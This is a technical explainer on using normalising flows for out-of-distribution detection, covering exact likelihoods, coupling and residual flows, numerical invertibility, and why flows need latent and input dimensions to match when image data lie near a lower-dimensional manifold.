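# Normalising flows as exact-likelihood detectors of out-of-distribution data, and the requirement that latent and input dimensions match

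## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a learned probability density

A normalising flow is a neural network that turns data, such as photographs, into simple random noise through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, one can calculate the exact probability density that the trained network assigns to any input. Researchers have tried to use this density for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Unfamiliar inputs should receive lower densities than familiar ones, but on images flows often produce the opposite order. Reversibility also requires the noise to have exactly as many coordinates as the data. Photographs seem to vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and this mismatch might contribute to the failure.

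### The OOD task

Most machine learning models are built on the assumption that the data they receive in use will resemble their training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-world assumption and give examples of it failing, such as users uploading selfies to a food classifier or a self-driving car encountering an object that never appeared in its training data. A standard classifier can only choose among its existing categories, so it labels the selfie as some kind of food, possibly with high confidence. Yang and colleagues want the classifier to reject the picture, and the car to warn its driver and hand over control. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that a classifier that gives an unknown input a known label shows its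 users no sign of the error.

Inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, such as a dog shown to a classifier of cat breeds. A covariate shift keeps the familiar classes but changes their appearance, as when sketches replace photographs. Semantic shifts can be hard to detect from raw input values. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, point out that a dog may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a cat with similar fur than two breeds of cat are to each other.

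Attackers can deliberately create unfamiliar inputs by altering an input slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Yang and colleagues count such adversarial examples as a covariate shift. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of stray road markings that could make a driverless car veer into oncoming traffic, and warns that developers have no foolproof defence. An OOD detector might catch some of these inputs, but attackers can target the detector too. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) distinguishes attacks that disguise an OOD input as normal from attacks that make a normal input look OOD. The detector in *TriScore* (2026) failed against an attacker who knew how it worked.

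### Probability and density

A probability density describes how tightly probability is packed around a point. Unlike a probability, it can exceed 1. In an example from University of Chicago lecture slides, the lifetime t of a battery, in days, has the density 2·exp(−2t), which equals 2 at t = 0. Probabilities are areas under the density curve, and the total area is 1. The chance that the battery lasts between half a day and a day is therefore exp(−1) − exp(−2), or about 23%.

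Density therefore depends on the units. With the same lifetimes in hours, the density at zero falls from 2 to one twelfth, while the chance of a lifetime between 12 and 24 hours is still 23%. The effect grows with the number of dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel. A distribution spread evenly over a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of length one half has a density of 2 to the power 3,072 inside the cube. Researchers work with the natural logarithm of such numbers, measured in nats, which here is about 2,129. The density that a trained model assigns to an input is called the likelihood, and its logarithm is the log-likelihood. Log-likelihoods in the thousands, positive or negative, are thus not unusual, and detection depends on how one input's value compares with another's.

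### From a density to a detector

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point where the density of normal data is at or below some threshold. The definition relies on what they call the concentration assumption, that normal data are concentrated in a small part of the input space while anomalies may occur anywhere.

1. Fit a density model to normal data. This step needs no examples of anomalies.
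2. Compute the log-likelihood of normal inputs that the model has not seen. The training inputs themselves will not do, because a flexible model can assign them inflated densities.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold accordingly. For a rate of 5% and 1,000 held-out inputs, the threshold goes between the 50th and 51st lowest scores. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes this setting, under which 95% of held-out normal inputs pass, as the typical one.
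4. Flag every new input that scores below the threshold.

A higher threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. Ruff and colleagues suggest accepting the extra alarms in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, where missing an anomaly has serious consequences, and avoiding them in monitoring tasks that produce a constant stream of data. Steps 2 and 3 fix the false-alarm rate at about 5%, even for a poor density model, as long as the normal data stay the same. They don't control how many anomalies the detector catches, which could be none.

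Suppose that a detector has a threshold of −110 nats and receives ten test inputs, five from the training distribution and five from elsewhere:

| Log-likelihood (nats) | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −92 | in-distribution | passes |
| −95 | in-distribution | passes |
| −97 | OOD | missed |
| −99 | in-distribution | passes |
| −104 | in-distribution | passes |
| −108 | OOD | missed |
| −113 | in-distribution | false alarm |
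| −115 | OOD | caught |
| −121 | OOD | caught |
| −130 | OOD | caught |

One of the five in-distribution inputs falls below the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. Three of the five OOD inputs fall below it, so the detection rate is 60%. Both rates depend on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this area is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one.

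The example contains 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The OOD input at −97 scores lower than two of the in-distribution inputs, the one at −108 scores lower than four, and the other three score lower than all five. That makes 2 + 4 + 15 = 21 correctly ordered pairs and an AUROC of 21/25, or 0.84. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair. Guessing yields 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank the two groups the wrong way round.

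If both distributions were known, the best score for detecting OOD inputs would be the likelihood ratio, the OOD density at a point divided by the in-distribution density there. Paplhám and colleagues derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate. A detector that uses only the in-distribution density omits the numerator. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that this omission does no harm when OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the input space, because the numerator is then constant and ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by low density. Real anomalies, such as photographs of another subject, are hardly uniform over all possible pixel values. Moreover, a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is generally not uniform in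 another, so even this justification depends on how one represents the data.

### Which models supply a density

Several kinds of generative model learn a distribution from examples and can produce new samples from it. Three of them turn a random vector z, the latent variable, into an artificial data point x. They differ in what they can calculate for a given input.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has a decoder that maps z to an image and adds Gaussian noise. The same image could have come from many different values of z, and its exact density is an integral over all of them, which is too expensive to compute. The VAE therefore uses a second network, the encoder, to propose a distribution q(z|x) over plausible latent values for a given x. Together the two networks provide a lower bound:

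log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x|z) over q(z|x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right measures how well the decoder can reproduce x. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it penalises proposals that differ from the latent distribution p(z), which is fixed in advance. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) caution in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, that the gap between the bound and the true value can be large. For anomaly detection, variation in the gap is more of a worry than its size, because if the gap differs between inputs, the bound can rank two inputs differently from the density itself.

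A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. It has no tractable likelihood. Its latent vector z usually has far fewer coordinates than an image, so its outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all images. Almost every real image lies off that surface, where the model's density is zero. Many GAN-based detectors therefore search for the z whose generated image is closest to the test image and use the remaining difference as the anomaly score.

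A normalising flow gives the exact likelihood of any input through the change-of-variables formula, which corrects the density of the noise for the network's stretching and shrinking. Duarte and colleagues note that, of these three families, only flows can evaluate the density of arbitrary data. Some models outside these families can too, including autoregressive models, which predict each coordinate from those before it. A flow therefore fits the four-step detector without any approximation of the model's density. However, the likelihood is exact only for the distribution that the flow has learned, which may differ from the one that produced the data. Ruff and colleagues also consider it a drawback that flows do not reduce the dimension of the data. They regard this as an argument against using flows on images, whose effective dimension is much smaller than their number of pixels.

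### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

Each point on a circle drawn on paper has two coordinates, horizontal and vertical, but a single number, the angle, is enough to locate it. The circle therefore has ambient dimension 2 and intrinsic, or effective, dimension 1. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) define these terms for manifolds in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. A manifold is a smooth shape on which a fixed number of coordinates is enough to describe the neighbourhood of any point. That number is its intrinsic dimension, and the dimension of the surrounding space is its ambient dimension.

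Suppose a circle of radius 1 is drawn with a line of width w, and probability is spread evenly over the ink. The inked area is about 2πw, so the density is about 1/(2πw), which is roughly 16 for a width of 0.01 and 1,600 for a width of 0.0001. A perfect circle has no width and therefore no area, so a distribution on it has no density over the plane in the usual sense, as Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. One can still define a density per unit of length along the curve, but an ordinary flow on the plane computes density per unit of area.

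The manifold hypothesis holds that high-dimensional data of practical interest lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues give an intuitive argument for it. Picking pixel values at random would in practice never produce a natural image, so natural images must occupy a tiny part of the space. One can also always deform a natural image slightly to get another, which suggests that natural images form a smooth surface rather than scattered points.

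Measurements also suggest that images have a low intrinsic dimension. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2 to the power d in d dimensions, so d can be estimated from how fast the number grows. Using 20 neighbours per image, they estimated a dimension of 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers each. To check the method, they generated dog pictures with a GAN in which only ten latent coordinates could vary, and the estimates settled around ten.

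The orders of magnitude are more reliable than the exact figures. With three neighbours instead of 20, the ImageNet estimate drops to 26, and some other estimators gave results that Pope and colleagues found unreasonable. They also call the manifold hypothesis controversial. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues allow looser versions, in which the data only cluster around a manifold or the dimension varies from place to place.

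### The usual test images

Experiments on flows often use two pairs of datasets. In the first, the training data are CIFAR-10, photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and the OOD data are SVHN, digits cropped from street-level photographs of house numbers. Both sets contain colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the ambient dimension is 3,072. In the second, the training data are Fashion-MNIST, images of clothing, shoes and bags, and the OOD data are MNIST, images of handwritten digits. Both sets contain greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the ambient dimension is 784. Recent work, such as the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), still uses SVHN as an OOD set.

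In both pairs, the unfamiliar images are also simpler, as measured by intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension of SVHN at 19 and CIFAR-10 at 26, again using 20 neighbours, and *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports a higher value for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST.

Several well-known flows trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to photographs like those they were trained on. They fail an easy test, because people can easily tell the two kinds of image apart and *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) calls the datasets trivially separable. The paper also shows that a linear rule, a weighted sum of pixel values with a cut-off, can separate Fashion-MNIST from MNIST. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), which examined CIFAR-10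 and SVHN, urges caution about using such generative models in unprotected systems that face the public.

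## How a normalising flow computes an exact likelihood

A normalising flow consists of a base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and an invertible network g that maps each input x to a latent vector z = g(x). In *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) explain that "flow" refers to the path that points take through a chain of simple steps, and "normalising" to the mapping from data to noise, which turns the data into samples from a prescribed distribution, often a normal one. According to another review, *Normalizing Flows* (2019), Tabak and Vanden-Eijnden defined the framework in 2010, several years before papers on approximate inference and density estimation made it popular.

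### The change-of-variables formula

Suppose x is a single number and g doubles it. Values of x between 0.5 and 0.51, and no others, map to values between 1 and 1.02, so the two intervals must have the same probability. Because the latent interval is twice as wide, its probability density is half as high. A standard Gaussian has density 0.242 at z = 1, so the model's density at x = 0.5 is twice that, or 0.484.

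The same reasoning works in D dimensions, with volumes in place of widths. Take a tiny region around x and the region around z that g maps it to. Both hold the same probability, and for tiny regions probability is density times volume:

p(x) · (volume around x) = p_Z(z) · (volume around z)

Dividing by the volume around x leaves p(x) equal to p_Z(z) times the ratio of the two volumes. As the region shrinks, this ratio approaches the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant. The Jacobian, written dg/dx, is a table of derivatives whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which z_i changes with x_j. Taking logarithms gives the change-of-variables formula:

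log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det dg/dx|

The base term, log p_Z(g(x)), is the log-density of the latent vector z = g(x). For a standard Gaussian it equals −½‖z‖² − (D/2)·log 2π, so it depends only on z's distance from the origin. The volume term, log |det dg/dx|, is positive where g expands volume and negative where g contracts it. The Jacobian dg/dx must be square to have a determinant, so z must have as many coordinates as x.

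Training a flow means adjusting g to raise the average of log p(x) over the training data. Papamakarios and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, estimated from the training examples. With the base term alone, the network could do well by sending every image close to the origin. The volume term counteracts this, falling by about 2,129 nats if g halves every coordinate of a 32 by 32 colour image. In *NICE*, Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014) describe this as a penalty on contraction that encourages the network to expand space around the data. Training and scoring require only g and its Jacobian determinant, while generating new images requires the inverse of g.

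A flow chains many steps. Its determinant is the product of the steps' determinants, so its volume term is the sum of their log-determinants. A designer therefore needs only simple invertible steps whose determinants are easy to compute.

In principle, such a chain can represent almost any smooth distribution. Papamakarios and colleagues prove this by replacing each coordinate with the probability of a value no larger than the observed one, given the coordinates before it. The results are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a similar map turns them into Gaussian noise. The proof assumes the density is positive everywhere and these conditional probabilities are differentiable. It shows that a suitable map exists but doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size will learn it.

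### Coupling layers

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the Jacobian has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. Standard methods for computing the determinant of a general D by D matrix take on the order of D³ operations, here about 29 billion, and training would repeat this for every image at every step. Flow designers avoid this computation by using triangular Jacobians, in which all entries on one side of the diagonal are zero. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries.

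A coupling layer produces such a matrix by splitting its input into two parts. It copies one part, x_a, and uses it to compute a shift t and a log-scale s for the other part, x_b. In the form given by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, the layer is:

z_a = x_a

z_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a))

The copied coordinates contribute ones to the diagonal of the Jacobian. Each coordinate in z_b depends on x_a and on only its counterpart in x_b, and its derivative with respect to that counterpart is exp(s). The diagonal therefore holds only ones and values of exp(s), and the log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of transformed coordinates.

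The functions s and t can be neural networks of any complexity because their derivatives appear only below the Jacobian's diagonal, where they do not affect the determinant. Inverting the layer also does not require inverting s or t. Since x_a passes through unchanged, one can read it off the output, recompute s and t from it, and undo the scaling and the shift.

For the input x = (1, 2), the layer copies the 1, and the network uses it to compute a shift of −1.5 and a log-scale of ln 2, which means multiplication by 2.

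1. The changed coordinate becomes (2 − 1.5) × 2 = 1, so z = (1, 1).
2. The base term is −½(1² + 1²) − log 2π = −1 − 1.838 = −2.838.
3. The Jacobian has 1 and 2 on its diagonal, 0 above it and some number k below it. Its determinant is 1 × 2 − 0 × k = 2, whatever k is, so the volume term is ln 2 = 0.693.
4. The log-likelihood is −2.838 + 0.693 = −2.145 nats, which corresponds to a density of about 0.117.

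To go back, the layer computes the same shift and scale from the copied 1, then recovers the other coordinate as 1/2 + 1.5 = 2.

A single coupling layer leaves part of its input unchanged, so flows alternate which part they change from one layer to the next. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio calculated that at least three layers are needed for every coordinate to influence every other, and they generally used four.

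### From NICE to residual flows

NICE, the first of the coupling designs, uses shifts without scaling. Each coupling layer has a Jacobian determinant of one, so it preserves volume. NICE ends with a layer that multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which lets the flow expand some directions more than others. These factors are the same for every input, so the volume term is constant and only the base term affects how images rank by likelihood.

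Researchers usually report the performance of such models in bits per dimension, the average number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each pixel value, so lower is better. For images with 3,072 values, a difference of one bit per dimension is 2,129 nats. NICE's test log-likelihood of 5,372 nats on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 4.5 bits per dimension.

RealNVP (real-valued non-volume preserving) adds scaling to the shifts, so its volume term differs between inputs. In *Density estimation using Real NVP*, Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016) split images in a checkerboard pattern in some layers, so that each of these layers changes half of the pixels using their neighbours. Other layers split the image by channels, the separate grids of values that represent it inside the network. At regular intervals, RealNVP moves half of the remaining coordinates straight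 into the latent vector, which saves computation without discarding any of them. It reached 3.49 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

Before each coupling layer, *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) rescales and shifts each channel, then mixes the channels by multiplying them by a small learned matrix W. Earlier flows had only reversed the order of the channels. Glow applies the same W at every position in an image of height h and width w, so the log-determinant of the mixing step is h · w · log |det W|. Glow reached 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, an improvement of about 300 nats per image over RealNVP.

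Autoregressive flows extend coupling by scaling and shifting each coordinate using all the coordinates before it. The Jacobian is still triangular. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) shows that a coupling layer is a special case and that the extra flexibility makes generation slower. The masked autoregressive flow can score an input in one pass through the network, but it needs D passes to generate one, because each new coordinate depends on those already produced. Slow generation hardly matters for OOD detection, which involves only scoring.

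Residual flows do without the triangular structure. Each block adds a correction to its input, z = x + r(x), and the designers constrain r so that it always brings points closer together. The block is then invertible, although finding the inverse takes repeated approximation. The log-determinant is an infinite series in the Jacobian of r. In one dimension, with r′ the slope of r, the series is:

log(1 + r′) = r′ − r′²/2 + r′³/3 − …

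Earlier invertible residual networks cut the series off after a fixed number of terms, which biases the likelihood. With a slope of 0.98, five terms give 0.764 instead of the true 0.683. An error of that size in each of 3,072 directions would add up to almost 250 nats. Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, removed the bias with a "Russian roulette" estimator. It computes two terms, decides at random how many more to compute, and gives later terms more weight to make up for the runs that stop before reaching them. The estimate is correct on average and takes about four terms to compute. The model reached 3.28 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

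An individual estimate can still be inaccurate. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) describes conditions under which the estimate's variance should grow without limit. For their reported results, Chen and colleagues computed 20 terms before estimating the rest, which made the random variation in the average test score negligible.

### Continuous flows and flow matching

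A continuous flow transforms noise into an image by moving a point along a path, instead of passing it through a chain of layers. A network v(x, t) gives the point's velocity at each position x and time t, from noise at time 0 to the image at time 1. Following the velocities backwards from an image recovers its noise vector.

The density along the path changes with the divergence of v, the rate at which neighbouring points spread apart. One computes it by adding up the derivative of each velocity component with respect to its own coordinate. These derivatives form the diagonal of the Jacobian of v, and their sum is its trace. The log-likelihood is:

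log p(x) = log p_Z(z) − ∫₀¹ div v(x_t, t) dt

Here x_t is the position at time t on the path from z to x. Suppose points in the plane move with velocity v(x) = x · ln 2. Each coordinate doubles between time 0 and time 1, so areas grow fourfold. The divergence is ln 2 + ln 2 = ln 4 ≈ 1.386 everywhere, so the log-density falls by 1.386.

Because the formula requires a trace and not a determinant, v can be almost any smooth network. The difficulty lies in training, since maximising the likelihood directly means solving for the whole path again and again. Flow matching avoids this. At each training step it:

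1. draws a noise vector z, a training image x and a random time t;
2. forms the mixture (1 − t)·z + t·x;
3. trains the network to output x − z, the velocity of a straight line from the noise to the image, by minimising the squared error.

Many such lines cross at each point, and the network learns their average velocity. This objective does not include the likelihood, which is computed afterwards from the learned velocities. A flow that generates good images therefore need not have the best likelihood.

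Scoring is also slower with a continuous flow than with a coupling flow, because following a path takes many evaluations of the network. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained continuous flows by flow matching in about 20 hours each. Computing likelihoods then took about six minutes per 1,000 images on their hardware, so testing detection on 19 kinds of image corruption, with 50,000 images of each, took roughly 100 hours.

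### Transformer-based flows

Interest in flows declined around 2021 and 2022 as other image generators overtook them, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). A team at Apple revived it with TarFlow, an autoregressive flow introduced in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024). TarFlow divides an image into patches and computes the scale and shift of each patch with a causal Transformer, a network in which information passes only from earlier patches to later ones. Successive blocks process the patches in different orders. TarFlow beat the best previous likelihoods by a large margin and generated images of competitive quality.

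A later version, STARFlow, puts most of its layers into one deep block and adds a few shallow blocks to refine details, according to *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026). *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced another version, iTARFlow, which generates an image and then removes noise from it in several steps. iTARFlow is still trained with a likelihood objective, and it produced competitive results on ImageNet at up to 256 by 256 pixels.

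These models keep the change-of-variables formula and the triangular Jacobian, and mainly improve the network that computes the scales and shifts. TarFlow also trains on images with added noise, as *Flowing Backwards* (2025) notes, and removes noise from the images it generates. A flow trained this way models the density of noisy images, so a clean test image would need the same kind of noise added before its score could be compared with those of the training images.

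### Where exactness stops

For coupling and autoregressive flows, the formula gives the model's density exactly, apart from rounding error, but that density may not match the data well. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a flow with the best possible training likelihood would put all its density on the training images and would fail even on new images from the same source. Real flows stop far short of this and assign some probability to other images. Many ways of distributing that probability give the same training likelihood, so the training objective alone doesn't determine how a flow scores unfamiliar images.

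Digital images raise another problem because their pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, while a flow models continuous quantities. The flow could place ever narrower and taller spikes of density on the whole numbers, increasing the likelihood without limit while learning nothing useful about images. The usual solution, dequantisation, adds random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value, so that each image fills a small cube instead of a single point. The probability of the original image is then the average density over its cube. The average log-density over the cube cannot exceed the logarithm of this probability, so it gives only a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood.

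Dequantisation makes the score of an image random, because each pass adds new noise and so gives a different latent vector and a somewhat different log-likelihood. Averaging several passes reduces this variation. The score also depends on the distribution of the noise. On CIFAR-10, the flow model Flow++ reached 3.29 bits per dimension with uniform noise and 3.09 when a second network learned what noise to add, a difference of more than 400 nats per image. In contrast, rescaling all pixels by the same factor shifts every log-likelihood equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

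A continuous flow gives an exact likelihood only in theory, because a computer follows the path in finite steps. In the example where points double their coordinates, taking ten equal steps, each with the velocity at its starting point, multiplies the coordinates by 1.95 instead of 2. Bomatter and colleagues used an adaptive solver, which adjusts its step sizes to limit this error.

Computing the exact divergence also takes a lot of computation for large images, since it requires a separate derivative for each of the D coordinates. Many implementations estimate it by drawing a random vector ε with independent standard Gaussian entries and computing εᵀJε, where J is the Jacobian of v. The expected value of this estimate is the trace of J, which equals the divergence, but using a single draw adds noise to the score.

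### Flows that cannot be inverted in practice

Rounding errors are usually harmless, but some flows magnify them enormously. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* with a coupling layer that multiplies one coordinate by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After ten such layers, the original value has shrunk by a factor of ten billion, while the added shifts total about 0.137. Because 32-bit floating-point numbers hold only about seven significant digits, almost all information about the original value is lost. The inverse multiplies by ten at each layer, which turns tiny rounding errors into huge ones.

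Behrmann and colleagues tested a Glow model and a Residual Flow, both trained on CIFAR-10. They passed 10,000 images from each OOD dataset through each network and back, then measured how far the reconstructions were from the originals. The datasets included photographs of textures and scenes, small ImageNet pictures and three kinds of random noise.

| Images | Glow: infinite error | Glow: mean error of the rest | Residual Flow: mean error |
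|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Places (scenes) | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | – | 0.017 |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | – | 0.0072 |
| Random two-valued noise | 100% | – | 0.0019 |

Glow failed on at least some images in every OOD dataset except SVHN. The Residual Flow never produced an infinite error, but it reconstructed CIFAR-10 and SVHN less precisely than Glow did.

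The constraint on a residual block limits how much its inverse can magnify an error, wherever the input lies. Coupling layers that only shift have a similar limit if one constrains the network that computes the shift. Layers that also scale have no limit that holds for all inputs, because the scale depends on the input and can come arbitrarily close to zero. During training, the volume term discourages such contraction only at the training data, so an OOD input can produce scales that training did not constrain.

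Behrmann and colleagues conclude that likelihoods from a flow that cannot be inverted numerically are not meaningful, because the change-of-variables formula no longer applies. The formula relies on matching small regions of the input and latent spaces, and this matching fails if rounding sends many different inputs to the same latent vector. The failure may go unnoticed, since scoring uses only the forward direction and can return an ordinary-looking number. It can also be visible in the score, as in a two-dimensional experiment where a flow with standard scaling returned undefined densities for points outside the region of its training data.

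However, a failed reconstruction measures errors in the inverse, which a detector never runs. The forward calculation that produces the score may be much more accurate, so the failure does not show how wrong the score is. Comparing the scores with higher-precision calculations would be a more direct test.

Flows can also fail on images like those they were trained on. Behrmann and colleagues searched within the dequantisation noise around photographs of faces from a scaling flow's training set and found altered images that looked the same as the originals but that the flow could not reconstruct. Restricting the scales to between 0.5 and 1 made flows more stable in other tests without reducing likelihood on CIFAR-10, but it did not prevent this failure. The Residual Flow remained stable, and Behrmann and colleagues recommend it for applications that involve OOD data.

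Glow reconstructed the house numbers in SVHN as accurately as the CIFAR-10 photographs it had been trained on, so numerical failure does not explain why flows trained on CIFAR-10 give higher likelihoods to SVHN.

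## Why the latent and input dimensions must match

A flow for 32 by 32 colour images turns 3,072 pixel values into 3,072 latent coordinates, although the photographs in CIFAR-10 seem to vary in only about 26 dimensions. The flow must keep all 3,072 coordinates because a smooth map with a smooth inverse cannot change the number of dimensions, and the change-of-variables formula needs a square Jacobian. The extra coordinates make flows computationally demanding. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, no flow can match their distribution exactly, and a higher likelihood no longer guarantees a better model.

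### Invertibility and the square Jacobian

Suppose a smooth map g turns D input coordinates into d latent coordinates, and a smooth inverse f turns them back. Applying g and then f leaves every input unchanged, so the product of their Jacobians is the D × D identity matrix, which has rank D. The product's rank is at most d because the Jacobian of g has only d rows, so D ≤ d. Applying the maps in the opposite order shows that d ≤ D, so d = D.

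This result is called the invariance of dimension, and *Generative Models* (2026) lists equal dimensions as a key constraint on flows. The result also holds for shapes inside the space. For example, a flow can bend and stretch a curve but cannot turn it into a filled region.

The map must be smooth as well as invertible. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, from which both numbers can be recovered. But if the second number is 0 and the first rises from just below 0.5 to exactly 0.5, the interleaved number jumps from about 0.409 to 0.5. A map has no Jacobian where it jumps, so the density formula does not apply.

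The formula also requires equal dimensions because only a square Jacobian has a determinant. A map from three coordinates to two flattens a small cube into a patch that has area but no volume, so the density can't be corrected by a ratio of volumes. Injective flows map a smaller latent space onto a surface in the input space. They use a different volume factor, which gives a density only for points on that surface.

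The Jacobian does not have to be triangular, however. *Likelihood-free inference with nuisance parameters through normalizing flows* (2026) describes flows that compute the whole Jacobian and penalise zero or negative determinants. The inputs are summary statistics rather than images, and training takes a few hours on a laptop even though the time to compute the determinant grows with the cube of the dimension. The penalty encourages invertibility only locally, so such a flow could still wrap its coordinates around a circle and map distant inputs to the same latent point.

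### Multi-scale designs

Some flows, such as RealNVP, keep the latent and input dimensions equal even though they move some coordinates into the latent vector early and process fewer in later layers. With three stages and a 32 by 32 colour image, such a design sets aside 1,536 coordinates after the first stage and 768 after the second, and passes the last 768 through the third. Together, the three groups form a latent vector of 3,072 coordinates, the same number as in the image. Later layers leave the coordinates already set aside unchanged, so the Jacobian stays square.

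Flow layers that reduce an image's height and width do not discard any values. *Spread Flows for Manifold Modelling* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses one "downsampling" layer to turn a 32 by 32 grid into four 16 by 16 grids, and another to turn those into sixteen 8 by 8 grids. Each arrangement holds the same 1,024 numbers.

### Memory and computation

Kumar, Poole and Murphy (2020), in *Regularized Autoencoders via Relaxed Injective Probability Flow*, argue that requiring latent and input dimensions to match leads to larger models that need more memory and computation, which makes flows harder to scale up than VAEs and GANs. Their own model, which is not a standard flow, has 128 latent coordinates for CIFAR-10, while a flow needs 24 times as many. The ratio is 96 for the 64 by 64 colour face images in their experiments. For 256 by 256 colour images, a flow needs 196,608 latent coordinates.

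A flow must carry every coordinate through to the end, whereas an ordinary encoder narrows, so its later layers handle few numbers. Setting some coordinates aside early reduces the flow's work. The networks that calculate scales and shifts inside a layer do not have to preserve dimension. In TarFlow, these networks are Transformers whose width and depth do not depend on the image size, but together they must still produce a scale and a shift for nearly every pixel value.

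Kumar and colleagues also point out that individual latent coordinates are less likely to capture high-level properties of the data when the dimension is not reduced. A detector that uses only the likelihood needs an accurate density but does not need interpretable coordinates.

### Data on a lower-dimensional surface

A flow with a Gaussian base distribution assigns a positive density to every point in the input space. If all the data lie on a curve in the plane, their distribution gives the curve a probability of one. The flow gives it a probability of zero because a curve has no area, so the two distributions differ whatever the flow has learned. Cunningham, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Normalizing Flows Across Dimensions*, conclude that a flow can at best learn a larger set that contains the data manifold (here, the curve), so it will also generate points off the manifold.

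Zhang and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a sine curve. They draw x₁ from a standard Gaussian and set x₂ = sin(2x₁), which gives data with two coordinates but only one intrinsic dimension. They train a flow with two coupling layers and a two-dimensional Gaussian base on this data, but it generates poor samples. In the latent space, the sine curve is still a curve, "curling up" as if to fill the plane.

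The training objective helps explain why the curve curls. The base term is higher for latent points near the origin, while the volume term increases with expansion. By winding the curve back and forth near the origin, the flow can stretch it lengthwise without moving its points far out. The curve can then come close to every part of the Gaussian, but it remains one-dimensional. Zhang and colleagues warn that this curling uses up network capacity and could make the latent vectors less useful as descriptions of the data.

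The curling remained when the data lay on the straight line x₂ = x₁, so the shape of the sine curve is not its cause, although the flow did generate reasonable samples for the line. A standard flow also failed on images of a grey square on a black background. Each 32 by 32 image had 1,024 coordinates, but only the brightness of the square varied, so the data had one intrinsic dimension.

The networks in these experiments were small, with 24 units per hidden layer for the curves, and a larger flow might have done better. But size alone does not explain the failures, because Zhang and colleagues' spread flow learned the sine curve and the grey squares with networks of the same structure. The spread flow's base distribution can lose dimensions during training.

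### Likelihoods without a maximum

A flow that cannot match the data exactly could still come very close by concentrating its density in a thin band around the surface. Maximum likelihood, the usual training method, encourages this but does not limit how thin the band becomes.

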